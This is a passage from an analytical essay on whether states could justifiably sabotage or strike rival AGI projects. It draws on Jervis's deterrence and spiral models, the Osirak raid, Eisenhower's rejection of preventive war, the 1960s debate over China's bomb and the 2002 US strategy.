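Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, proposed in 2004 that states could use force preventively if institutions held them accountable for it. Lango describes the proposal as a new "institutional framework" that includes traditional just war principles, though he complains that Buchanan and Keohane didn't work out how to formulate those principles. A state that wanted to attack would first present its evidence to the Security Council, and might turn to a coalition of democracies if the Council was deadlocked. An impartial body would examine the case again after the attack. The attacker would face penalties if its evidence proved false, while states that had opposed the attack would help pay for the aftermath if it turned out to be justified.

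The penalties would discourage a government from exaggerating a threat, which matters when the evidence comes from its own spies. They would suit claims of a hazard better than charges of aggression, because outside experts can assess technical safeguards more easily than a president's intentions. But China would hardly submit its case to a coalition of democracies. A government also couldn't present its evidence openly and then carry out covert sabotage, since it would have warned the target.

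It would also be difficult to judge the attack afterward. Investigators might recover records showing that AI systems had been directing their own research. But they would still have to decide whether the developers would have lost control without the attack, which would have destroyed the chance to find out. Unless the records showed a system already acting against its developers, both governments could keep claiming they were right.

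### Common rules

Agreeing on safeguards beforehand would avoid some of these problems. *Against racing to AGI* compares the incentives of two states that each choose whether to race, and scores the outcomes as follows for one of them:

| View of the race | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| *Against racing to AGI* | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

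With the first set of scores, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. With the second, it does better by doing what its rival does. If r is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5r and racing is worth

3r + (1 − r)

Holding back is therefore better when r is above one third. If a penalty took one point from a state that raced alone, the threshold would fall to a quarter. The paper's scores only rank the outcomes, so these fractions aren't estimates, but they show why both trust and penalties matter. The result also depends on believing that joint restraint is better than winning alone. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence and use it to dominate may prefer winning alone.

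The paper recommends agreements on testing and safety rules, or on not building AGI at all if the risks are too great. States would need ways to check one another's compliance and penalize violations. The paper mentions severe economic sanctions but notes that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist. It leaves open whether governments should pursue MAIM, since sabotage might escalate, but suggests that deterrence could give states time to cooperate.

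Yudkowsky, of MIRI, has proposed enforcing a moratorium by bombing data centres. As MIRI notes in its essay on MAIM, this assumes that governments can detect dangerous progress early enough and that destroying the data centre would prevent smarter-than-human AI. In late 2025 MIRI researchers drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, track advanced chips and ban some research. Because members would accept these limits too, they could object to an outsider's project without claiming special rights for their own, but the outsider's refusal to sign still wouldn't be an attack.

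Inspection may be the hardest part. In another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed. Inspectors who examined an AI model's algorithms and training data might learn a great deal about its owner's economy and armed forces, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe prefer a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. This could ease fears of a hidden weapons programme, but it wouldn't stop a civilian company from losing control of its system. *Against racing to AGI* is more hopeful about monitoring the large computing clusters that frontier AI may continue to need, although more efficient algorithms could make this harder.

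### One strike on one data centre

Suppose China fires missiles at a remote American data centre where AI systems have begun designing their successors. The strike destroys the project and kills twelve people on the night shift. Beijing could plead self-defence against a bid for dominance, or it could say that it was averting a danger to everyone. What investigators found afterwards would affect the two pleas differently:

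| What investigators find | Self-defence | Danger to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| American leaders had the system under firm control and planned to disarm China with it | Much stronger | Much weaker |
| The company had promised to share the system with all countries, but was losing control of it | Much weaker | Much stronger |
| China was running a similar project with no better safeguards | Weaker, since China was also seeking an advantage | Very weak |
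| The United States had offered inspections, and China had refused them | Weaker | Weaker |

Under the 1974 definition, the strike would probably look like aggression in all four cases. The findings would matter more to other governments deciding whether to condemn China, impose sanctions on it or quietly accept the strike. Britain might side with Washington as an ally in the first case, but in the second it would be among the countries China claimed to be protecting.

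The two pleas would also commit China to different conduct afterwards. If it had struck to prevent American dominance, it might strike again at a safe project that gave the United States too large a lead. If it had struck because the system was dangerous, it would have to leave the Americans alone once they adopted adequate safeguards, and accept the same safeguards itself. It might also owe compensation for the damage even if its plea of necessity succeeded, whereas a state acting in lawful self-defence generally owes its attacker none.

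## Whether threats restrain a rival or alarm it

China would not have to justify a strike if a threat had already persuaded the United States to hold back. Whether a threat could work depends partly on why the United States was racing. If it wanted to dominate China, it might give up once the attempt looked too dangerous, but if it was racing because it feared Chinese domination, a threat from Beijing would confirm that fear and give it a reason to hurry.

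The American political scientist Robert Jervis described a deterrence model, in which threats restrain a rival, and a spiral model, in which they alarm it, in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Much of the disagreement about MAIM's stability is about which model fits.

### Expansionists and frightened states

In the deterrence model, a state faces an expansionist that keeps looking for weakness. Concessions make things worse, because the expansionist concludes its opponent will give way again. Even small disputes matter, since they affect its estimate of the opponent's resolve. The usual example is from 1938, when Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. Hitler seems to have concluded that they would not fight for Poland either, and he invaded it the following year.

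In the spiral model, neither side wants to conquer the other. One buys weapons to protect itself, the other responds by buying its own, and both end up poorer and more afraid. Jervis adds a psychological step that makes the process hard to stop. Leaders know that their own intentions are peaceful and assume that their rivals know it too, so when a rival arms anyway, they conclude that it must be planning an attack. An American president who was sure that the United States would never abuse superintelligence might see Chinese sabotage as plain aggression and not realize that China's leaders had acted out of fear.

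The two models imply opposite policies. A threat that would restrain an expansionist state would alarm a fearful one. A concession would calm the fearful state but encourage the expansionist. Jervis thought American hawks and doves in the Cold War disagreed more about what the Soviet Union wanted than about how deterrence works. He also recognised that a state can be greedy and frightened at once.

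The MAIM paper's phrase "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" describes an expansionist state. Many Americans who favour racing say they only want to stay ahead of China, which is what a fearful state would want, but an expansionist state would probably say the same.

### How sure a government has to be

Some invented figures show what a government must believe before a threat is worthwhile. Say that a threat gains 10 if the rival is an expansionist, because the rival backs down, and costs 5 if the rival is merely afraid, because the rival speeds up and fortifies its projects. If p is the chance that the rival is an expansionist, the threat is worth

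10p − 5(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above one third. More generally, with a gain of G and a cost of C, the threat pays when

p > C / (G + C)

If alarming a frightened nuclear power could start a war, the harm might be 20 instead of 5, and the government would have to be at least two-thirds sure that the rival was expansionist to justify a threat. A believable promise to leave a compliant rival alone reduces the harm. If it cut the harm to 2, a one-in-six chance that the rival was expansionist would be enough.

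These thresholds compare a threat with doing nothing, but the government could also offer something, such as mutual inspections. If the offer gained 4 with a fearful rival and lost 2 with an expansionist, the original threat would be better than the offer only when p exceeded about 43 per cent.

It is hard to estimate p from a rival's behaviour, because expansionists and frightened states do many of the same things. Both might fortify their projects, for example, which Hendrycks and Khoja would take as a sign of hostility. Suppose a government starts with p at one third, and that 80 per cent of expansionists and 60 per cent of frightened states would fortify their projects. Seeing the fortifications should raise its estimate only to 40 per cent. If the government had already threatened the project, the fortifications would be even weaker evidence of hostility, since the threat gave a peaceful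 state a good reason to build them.

### Whether AI development looks offensive or defensive

Jervis returned to the subject in a 1978 essay, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A security dilemma exists when the measures a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. He thought its severity depended on whether attacking is easier than defending, which affects what weapons states should buy and whether they should strike first in a crisis. It also depended on whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. For example, a state that can protect itself with short-range anti-aircraft guns worries its neighbours less than one that needs bombers.

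| | Others cannot tell offence from defence | Others can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking is easier | Very dangerous, since even peaceful states must prepare to attack | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states can identify themselves |
| Defending is easier | States stay suspicious, but all of them can be fairly secure | Very stable |

Military AI work is hard to tell apart from civilian work, because a company can use the same data centre to train a model for hospitals and a model that finds flaws in military software. Kreps and colleagues point out that progress in AI can't be counted the way missiles can, because it lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Most developers are also companies, whose commercial plans may not match their governments' intentions, so a Chinese analyst could misread a foreign product launch as national policy.

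MAIM would worsen the problem in one respect, by making fortification look suspicious. Fortification is normally among the clearest signs of a defensive purpose, since a concrete roof can't be used to attack anyone.

The offence-defence balance is harder to judge. Attackers probably have the advantage against AI projects as long as company security is poor. If a finished superintelligence could protect itself, attackers would also have a reason to strike before it was complete, which is why RAND's commentary warned of a hair-trigger balance. The effect of superintelligence on warfare is more disputed. MAIM's proponents expect it to overwhelm any defence, which would put AI in the most dangerous cell of the table. Fearon expects nuclear deterrents to survive, which would make AI a source of constant suspicion but leave the great powers fairly secure.

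### Kreps's case for moving faster

Sarah Kreps builds on Jervis's work in her chapter of the collection. She argues that the years before AGI are more dangerous than its arrival, because governments will not know what their rivals can do, what they intend or where their red lines are. She cites the period from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that reaching AGI quickly could be safer than approaching it slowly, provided governments can see enough of one another's progress.

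Governments could learn a good deal from published test results, the amount of computing a company uses and the electricity its data centres consume, so Kreps's proposal does not require companies to publish their code. She also thinks AGI could help calm crises. A government might use it to estimate how a blockade would affect a rival's domestic politics, or how likely a proxy conflict would be to spread. If rival governments built separate simulation systems but agreed on how to test them, their forecasts might converge enough to give diplomats a common starting point.

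Kreps concedes that a state could end up at a disadvantage if it opened its projects while its rival's stayed hidden. She also admits that an AI system's errors could compound across a chain of decisions and cause the escalation the system was supposed to prevent.

Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, considers speed itself the danger. He notes that AI companies used to hold back some finished models for many months, but by 2025 they typically described external testing that lasted days or weeks. He attributes the change partly to maturing safety processes and partly to competition. The disagreement also reflects different forecasts. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so she worried about a long period of ambiguity. Brundage expected that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

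Kreps is persuasive about false alarms. A government that could see that a rival's new data centre was running a cloud service would have no reason to sabotage it. But better information does not solve the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described. If Chinese officials could see that an American lead was about to become permanent, they might attack because of what they saw.

A simulation game about the AI race gives weak support to this worry. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), players whose governments saw themselves as falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The game's developers said this concern had grown over time. Disruptions to the chip supply in the game slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. Players can start a war without losing anything, so their choices may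 be better evidence of what seems logical than of what a president would do.

### What the Osirak raid did to Iraq's nuclear effort

Israel's attack on Iraq's nuclear programme provides evidence from a real government. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor that was nearly ready to run. Twelve days later the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council said Iraq was entitled to compensation and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under international inspection.

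*Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, uses Iraqi sources and reaches a mixed conclusion about Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. For years many people had treated the raid as proof that a preventive strike could work. Braut-Hegghammer found that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had no organised programme to build one. Osirak was also poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, partly because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein's government began a secret weapons programme. It released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to run much of the work, and the staff grew from hundreds to thousands.

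The raid pushed Iraq towards enriching uranium, a slower and harder route than the reactor would have offered if Iraq had managed to misuse it. But by Braut-Hegghammer's account, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later, when the Gulf War interrupted the programme.

Defenders of the raid give more weight to what Saddam wanted. Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied captured Iraqi records, argued in 2011 that he had hoped for years to use a bomb as cover for a conventional war against Israel. If so, Iraq might have started a weapons programme anyway, with a working reactor to help it. Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the raid may be part of the reason. Nobody can know how the programme would have developed without the raid, but defenders have to explain why it became so much larger and better organised soon afterwards.

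Saddam invaded two of his neighbours within ten years, so he was closer to Jervis's expansionist than to a state that merely wanted security. Yet Israel's 1981 attack on his reactor made him try harder to get a bomb. He had also kept going after saboteurs damaged parts for the reactor in France in 1979 and Iranian aircraft bombed the site in 1980. The simple test assumes that an expansionist backs down when threatened, so it may overstate how well threats work.

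Iraq also became harder to watch. International inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s and did not discover how much work was happening elsewhere until after the Gulf War. An attack on an American or Chinese AI company could similarly destroy the projects foreigners knew about and leave a government determined to continue in secret. The comparison is imperfect because a secret AI project would need a great deal of computing power, though a superpower could supply that far more easily than Iraq could enrich uranium.

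Expecting an attack can be enough to start a spiral. Dolzikova and Savill (2024) worried that Iran might rush to build a nuclear weapon if it thought Israel was about to strike, and that Israel might strike because it expected the rush. They thought the timing favoured Israel, which could attack within days or weeks, while Iran would probably need several months to a year to produce a weapon. In an AI race, the timing might favour the target. Cyber operations can take months to prepare, while a threatened company that had held off on automated research could start it immediately.

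### An American report and the Chinese reply

The MAIM paper discusses sabotage by any state, but *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, considers how the United States might stop China in particular. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published it in August 2026. Stokes assumes that AGI exists or soon will, without predicting whether it will arrive, and asks how it would affect the rivalry between the two countries.

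Much of the report is cautious. Stokes finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but that Chinese AI developers do not organise their work around it as Silicon Valley does, and might never do so. He also denies that AGI would automatically make its owner dominant. A state would have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence at a reasonable cost, and sometimes this could prove unworkable. He considers five ways in which AGI could shift power:

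- faster economic growth
- control over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale loss of control
- the political effects that follow from the rest

He then goes through the choices two governments would face while both were pursuing AGI, when one was close to it, when only one had it, and when both had it.

The report makes nine recommendations to American policymakers, including keeping American technology from helping Chinese AI development, tracking progress towards AGI, opening diplomatic channels with China, and preparing to copy or steal AGI if China gets it first. The one that attracted attention was to run a "scenario exercise" on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

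The report describes missile and bomb attacks as the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate, but press accounts made it sound like a plan for war. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage saying that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's systems. In TechRadar's version of the same passage, Stokes says the United States should do so. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, also presents the strikes as a proposal.

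The coverage had some basis, however. Stokes did list preventive strikes among the options the government should consider, and he said at a public event that American agencies should work out what intelligence would justify them. William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how China might use them in the future.

The Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, replied with an angry editorial that called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said China would not let the "fantasy" succeed. The newspaper was mostly alarmed that Stokes's ideas could later become official policy. It traced the links between CNAS and the American government and noted that Stokes had worked in the White House. It also took his remark about working "backwards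 from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he had set out to influence policy, but Stokes had been comparing AI with the way officials once reasoned about nuclear weapons.

Another Chinese outlet, Guancha, called the report's idea extremely reckless in the headline of *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026). It accused the think tank of using a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure, and of pushing technological competition towards a shooting war.

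The spiral model predicts this way of reading a rival. An American who wanted only to prepare for a bad scenario would have seen the exercise as prudent, while the editorial presented it as a sign of where American policy was heading. But the editorial said the report showed how urgently countries needed to cooperate on AI, and it did not call for more Chinese weapons or a faster AI programme. It doesn't support the deterrence model either, since nothing in it suggests that China would slow its research.

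One editorial is weak evidence of Beijing's view. The Global Times is known for using harsher language than Chinese diplomats, and it had reasons to make the report sound official. An essay published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy is much calmer. It acknowledges that no major power wants to fall behind but argues that some of the worst AI risks cross borders and belong on the agenda of high-level meetings between China and the United States. It may not represent the government's view either. Neither text shows how Chinese leaders would respond to a private warning from an American president.

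### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, CNAS notes, told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussions. They were due to discuss AI governance again in Washington in September. Early that month, Stokes said the best outcome he could expect was for both sides to find the talks constructive.

A working channel could ease some of the dangers in the spiral model. If a Chinese training run failed in suspicious circumstances, Beijing could ask Washington about it before retaliating. If American intelligence saw signs of a recursion, Washington could demand an explanation before deciding on sabotage. A channel that both sides trusted would make it less dangerous to threaten a fearful state, because the state making the threat could explain what it objected to and what it would leave alone. But an expansionist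 state could use the channel to gain time with false reassurances.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspections and agreed limits. The leaders' decision in May to open a channel is weak evidence for this, since Mazarr saw little sign that either government was thinking in terms of such threats, and the two countries may have had enough reason to talk without them. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation to a series of game-theory models of the AGI race, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. In Jervis's terms, a shared danger makes mutual restraint more valuable to each state, even if neither has become less suspicious of the other.

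## Why Eisenhower rejected preventive war

The United States faced the loss of its decisive nuclear lead after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. American officials expected the Soviets to be able to devastate the United States by the mid-1950s, and several wanted to go to war before then. President Dwight Eisenhower considered preventive war privately in 1953 and publicly rejected it in 1954.

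### A lead that was hard to use

In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on Soviet targets. The Soviet Union had only a few bombs, and its aircraft could reach American cities only on one-way flights. The logic of the commitment problem implied that this was a good time for the United States to fight.

American planners were less confident. A military committee reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could meanwhile have overrun Western Europe. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989) that officials avoided confrontation in 1950 because they felt unready, and grew bolder from about 1952 as new weapons arrived. He found that talk of preventive war was common until late 1954. *War for Peace* (1990), by Russell Buhite and Christopher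 Hamel, follows the same debate from 1945 to 1955 and shows that it went on inside the government as well as in public.

*NSC 68*, the National Security Council's secret review of American strategy from April 1950, warned that Americans "in the ascendancy of their strength stand in their deepest peril". It expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954. It still advised against starting a war, because an attack probably would not force a Soviet surrender and many Americans would find it repugnant. It recommended a large military build-up instead.

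### Those who wanted war, or the threat of it

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the best-known proposal, in speeches and articles between 1945 and 1948. He wanted an international authority to hold all atomic weapons. He argued that if the Soviet Union refused to join, the Western powers should threaten it with war, and he accepted that they might have to carry out the threat. He later denied having held this view, but admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview, saying that a threat is useless unless one is prepared to act on it.

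Russell's plan resembles MAIM more than most of the others do, because Moscow could have avoided war by accepting inspection and international control. It was also compellence, since the Soviet bomb programme was already under way.

General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country could threaten it. According to History News Network, Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, circulated a memorandum by Groves and urged that every American war plan include atomic bombing.

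In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in Boston that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, which would make them "aggressors for peace". The State Department disowned the speech, and President Truman later moved Matthews to the embassy in Dublin. A few days after the speech, General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him. Truman then said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, not of free countries.

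The Air Force kept studying the question despite these rebukes. A staff paper of August 1953 warned that the United States would soon be in a militarily unmanageable position. In a project called Control, officers at Anderson's old college worked out how American air power might force the Soviet government to accept a list of demands, with atomic attacks to follow if it refused.

### Eisenhower's letter to Dulles

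The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device on 12 August 1953. On 8 September Eisenhower sent a memorandum to John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state (printed in *United States National Security Policy* by the State Department's Office of the Historian). He thought the United States could deter an attack by staying able to do more damage than it would suffer. But he worried that the cost of doing this indefinitely would drive the country either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment.

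Most advocates of preventive war feared that the Soviet Union would attack once it was strong enough, but Eisenhower feared what deterrence would do to the United States even if it worked. He also took a practical interest in the Soviet programme and sent questions about it to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who answered them nine days after the memorandum in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities* (Strauss, 1953).

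That October Eisenhower approved a strategy that relied more on nuclear weapons and less on expensive armies. If it kept deterrence affordable, his argument for war no longer held. He later warned again, in *Letter From Eisenhower to John Foster Dulles*, that the price of security might lead to "a dangerous degree of regimentation". By then his remedy was a reliable agreement with Moscow to reduce armaments.

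In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, suggested that the United States consider provoking a war before the Soviet thermonuclear threat matured. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, condemned the idea as contrary to American principles. Eisenhower rejected preventive war at a press conference in August. The National Security Council's main policy paper, which officials drafted in December and Eisenhower approved in January 1955, ruled out both preventive war and acts meant to provoke one.

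### His reasons

When a reporter asked about calls for preventive war from "people in high places", Eisenhower (1954), in *The President's News Conference*, defined such a war as a "quick police action" that avoids a much worse catastrophe later. He said nuclear weapons had made this impossible. "That isn't preventive war; that is war," he said of a conflict that left several cities in ruins and many thousands of people dead, because it would have prevented nothing.

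He also doubted that victory would be worth having. In a speech at Quantico in June 1954, he asked officers to imagine winning and being left with a devastated region from the Elbe to Vladivostok, without government or communications and full of starving people. He told the National Security Council that year that occupying such a territory would be far beyond American resources. This objection would hold even if American cities escaped damage.

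America's allies were another obstacle. At a meeting in Bermuda in December 1953, Winston Churchill and his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, discussed with the Americans how to respond to a new attack in a place such as Korea. Dulles (1953) recorded that the British feared an immediate atomic response would be "morally repellant to most of the world" and wanted time for public opinion to develop. Since they had these doubts even about responding to aggression, they would hardly have supported an unprovoked war. Churchill had privately favoured an ultimatum to Moscow in 1948, before the Soviet Union had the bomb, but by 1953 Britain was within range of Soviet bombers and had more to lose.

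Eisenhower would also have needed support at home. In September 1954 Chinese forces were shelling Quemoy, a small island held by the Chinese Nationalists. In *Memorandum Prepared by the Secretary of State*, Dulles wrote that Quemoy could provide the issue for a war with China "if we want such a war". But he doubted that the administration could use it without Congress, and he expected the nation to be sharply divided. In January 1956, after a briefing on how badly a Soviet attack would damage the United States, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that only a surprise American attack could reduce the losses. He thought such an attack would violate American traditions and be impossible in practice, because Congress would have to declare war in secret and the attack would have to begin before the session ended.

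Morality is the hardest of his reasons to weigh. When another reporter asked whether his objections were only military, Eisenhower said there were moral and political reasons too, but a ridiculous idea did not require them. He illustrated this with a story about a monk who had seven reasons for leaving the church. The first was that he was thrown out, so nobody needed to hear the other six. Eisenhower had not always been so wary of atomic weapons. *Candor And Korea*, a history of his early nuclear policy, reports that he and Dulles agreed in March 1953 that the taboos on using them "would have to be destroyed". World opinion held them back at that point.

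Eisenhower's main public argument was therefore that preventive war would do too much damage. This was a very strong argument against nuclear war, but it would be much weaker against an attack that really was quick and limited.

### Preemption stayed in the plans

Eisenhower did not promise that the United States would wait to be attacked. NSC 68 had already called for American forces to strike, if possible, before a Soviet attack landed, and that remained part of military planning. At a briefing in March 1954, an officer asked General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bombers, how his plans fitted a policy of never striking first. LeMay said he was not advocating preventive war, but he believed the United States would strike first if an enemy pushed it far enough into a corner.

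A White House memorandum of 8 December 1954 records that Eisenhower insisted that if American forces were to stay in Europe, the United States must keep the freedom to use atomic weapons first when those forces were threatened. Officials drafted the policy against preventive war that same month. The following March he said that any action starting a war would have to come from the other side, according to Past Daily's *Eisenhower Holds A Press Conference March 2 1955*.

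These positions are compatible if the American response depends on what the Soviet Union does. For a preventive war, Washington would have had to choose a date and give Congress a reason, whereas preemption required warning of an attack, bombers ready to leave quickly and a president able to decide in time. The distinction therefore affected what the armed forces prepared for. It also affected careers. Anderson lost his command for offering to start a war, while LeMay, who planned to strike first in an emergency, went on to lead the Air Force.

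The line between preemption and preventive war was not perfectly clear. LeMay might have seen preparations for an attack where Eisenhower saw an exercise. Eisenhower's 1956 diary entry also suggests that he had doubts about some forms of preemption, because the briefing had assumed a month's warning and he still thought launching a surprise attack was politically impossible. But the distinction seems to have mattered to his administration, which would otherwise have had little reason to reject the studies of 1953 and 1954.

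### The plan to stop China's bomb

In the early 1960s the United States considered a much smaller attack, on China's nuclear facilities. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified records. President Kennedy called a nuclear-armed China "intolerable" and mused to advisers that an "anonymous airplane" might destroy the facilities, since there were only a couple.

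In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to make China sign a nuclear test ban. The list included blockade, sabotage by the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, conventional air attacks and a tactical nuclear strike. But LeMay, then acting chairman, called overt force "unrealistic". China might retaliate, and even if force made it sign, nothing would guarantee that it kept to the treaty.

The Joint Chiefs thought force would work better with Soviet help, but the Soviets would not give it. In July Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman raised the subject with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who replied that nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained". In September the son of the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly that far inland without being shot down. He did not want another failure like the Bay of Pigs, the invasion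 of Cuba by American-backed exiles in 1961. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack instead.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did the most to change the argument. He concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China, which could not strike back at American territory. He expected China to be cautious and to want the weapons mainly to deter an attack.

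In his study of military action, completed in April 1964, Johnson acknowledged that an attack on China's nuclear sites would remove India's most immediate reason for building a bomb, and possibly Japan's. But he cautioned that the Americans might not know about every site, and that a successful attack would gain only four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson favoured an attack only in response to major Chinese aggression. He also thought world opinion might accept one if China openly flouted a worldwide arms control agreement, but no such agreement existed.

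George Rathjens, an arms control official, later objected that Johnson had given too little weight to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He also argued that the United States would suffer far more than China if each lost two or three of its largest cities.

In early September 1964, William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, made a proposal that bears directly on MAIM. He suggested that Secretary of State Dean Rusk hint in a speech that the United States might attack Chinese nuclear sites. Johnson opposed even a hint, because a warning would help China foil an attack, stir fears of war abroad and give Beijing a justification for its weapons. The hint might have been a deterrent threat before China began its programme, but by September China was weeks from a test.

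On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided to let China test its bomb rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open a joint operation with the Soviet Union, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. Johnson was also campaigning for election as the candidate of peace. China carried out the test on 16 October.

The Americans had expected a plutonium bomb and watched a suspected reactor at Baotou, but radioactive debris from the test showed that the Chinese had used enriched uranium, which came from Lanzhou. Robert Johnson's study had described the Lanzhou plant as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable", although the plant had produced satisfactory material that January. Saboteurs who destroyed only Baotou could have left the uranium for the first bomb untouched.

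Washington then relied on its own nuclear forces, trade controls and promises to protect its allies. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, also describe a programme before the Chinese test to play down its importance, partly through unattributed articles in foreign newspapers. They think an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. They base this on how cautiously China later behaved, which Kennedy could not have known, though Robert Johnson had predicted it.

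### What carries over to AI

Eisenhower's position most resembles that of a country that already has a decisive AI system and expects a rival to build one, whereas MAIM usually concerns a country that is behind. In both cases a government must decide whether waiting is safe, and in 1954 and 1964 the United States decided that it was safe enough.

The case against preventive war depended on deterrence. A Soviet or Chinese bomb did not destroy American bombs, so the United States could lose its monopoly and still threaten retaliation. If a rival's superintelligence could defeat nuclear retaliation, as Hendrycks and his co-authors fear, a government that followed Eisenhower's example could lose its last chance to protect itself. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces would survive, the reasons for patience apply well to AI, at least when the fear is that a rival will dominate. Neither precedent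 is much help with the risk of losing control of an AI, since a Soviet bomb could not act without orders.

A cyberattack that ruined a training run would also destroy no cities and leave no territory to occupy, so it might pass for the "quick police action" that Eisenhower thought impossible. If it stayed secret, allies and Congress would not know to object. His reasons are therefore strong arguments against missile strikes on a nuclear power but weak ones against covert sabotage.

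The China study is a better guide to sabotage, because its options included a raid by a hundred men. Robert Johnson's doubts about intelligence, rebuilding and delay apply to an AI project with little change. Delaying a Chinese bomb by four or five years was not worth the risk in 1964, when the United States expected to be able to live with one. A government that did not expect to survive a rival's superintelligence might risk a great deal to delay it by six months.

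## What followed when prevention was called preemption

Eisenhower's administration ruled out preventive war but kept preemption in its plans. In September 2002, a year after the attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush published a national security strategy that used the word "preemption" for both.

### The 2002 strategy

The White House made the argument in the strategy's fifth chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*. It began with the traditional rule that a state may strike first against an imminent attack, and noted that lawyers usually looked for a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces. It argued that terrorists and "rogue states" would not mobilise, because they knew they would lose a conventional war, but could hide chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and use them without warning. It concluded that the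 United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to its enemies' capabilities and objectives.

This argument is partly reasonable, because if an enemy can attack without mobilising, a government has to look for other signs that an attack is coming, such as intercepted orders. But capabilities and objectives show only that an enemy might attack one day, which is what governments considering preventive war have always feared. The strategy kept the word "preemption" but dropped the requirement that an attack be imminent, which had distinguished preemption from prevention.

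The administration also argued that deterrence would no longer be enough. It said Soviet leaders had been cautious and had treated nuclear weapons as a last resort, whereas rogue leaders gambled with their people's lives, and terrorists who wanted to die had no country to retaliate against. In the strategy, the administration promised not to use force in every case, to consult allies and to improve its intelligence. It also warned other nations not to use preemption as a pretext for aggression, but offered no way to recognise one.

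These reasons do not carry over well to AI. A large data centre is hard to hide, and MAIM works only against governments that respond to threats. If American officials thought China's leaders were too reckless to deter, the 2002 argument would apply to those leaders, but MAIM would not.

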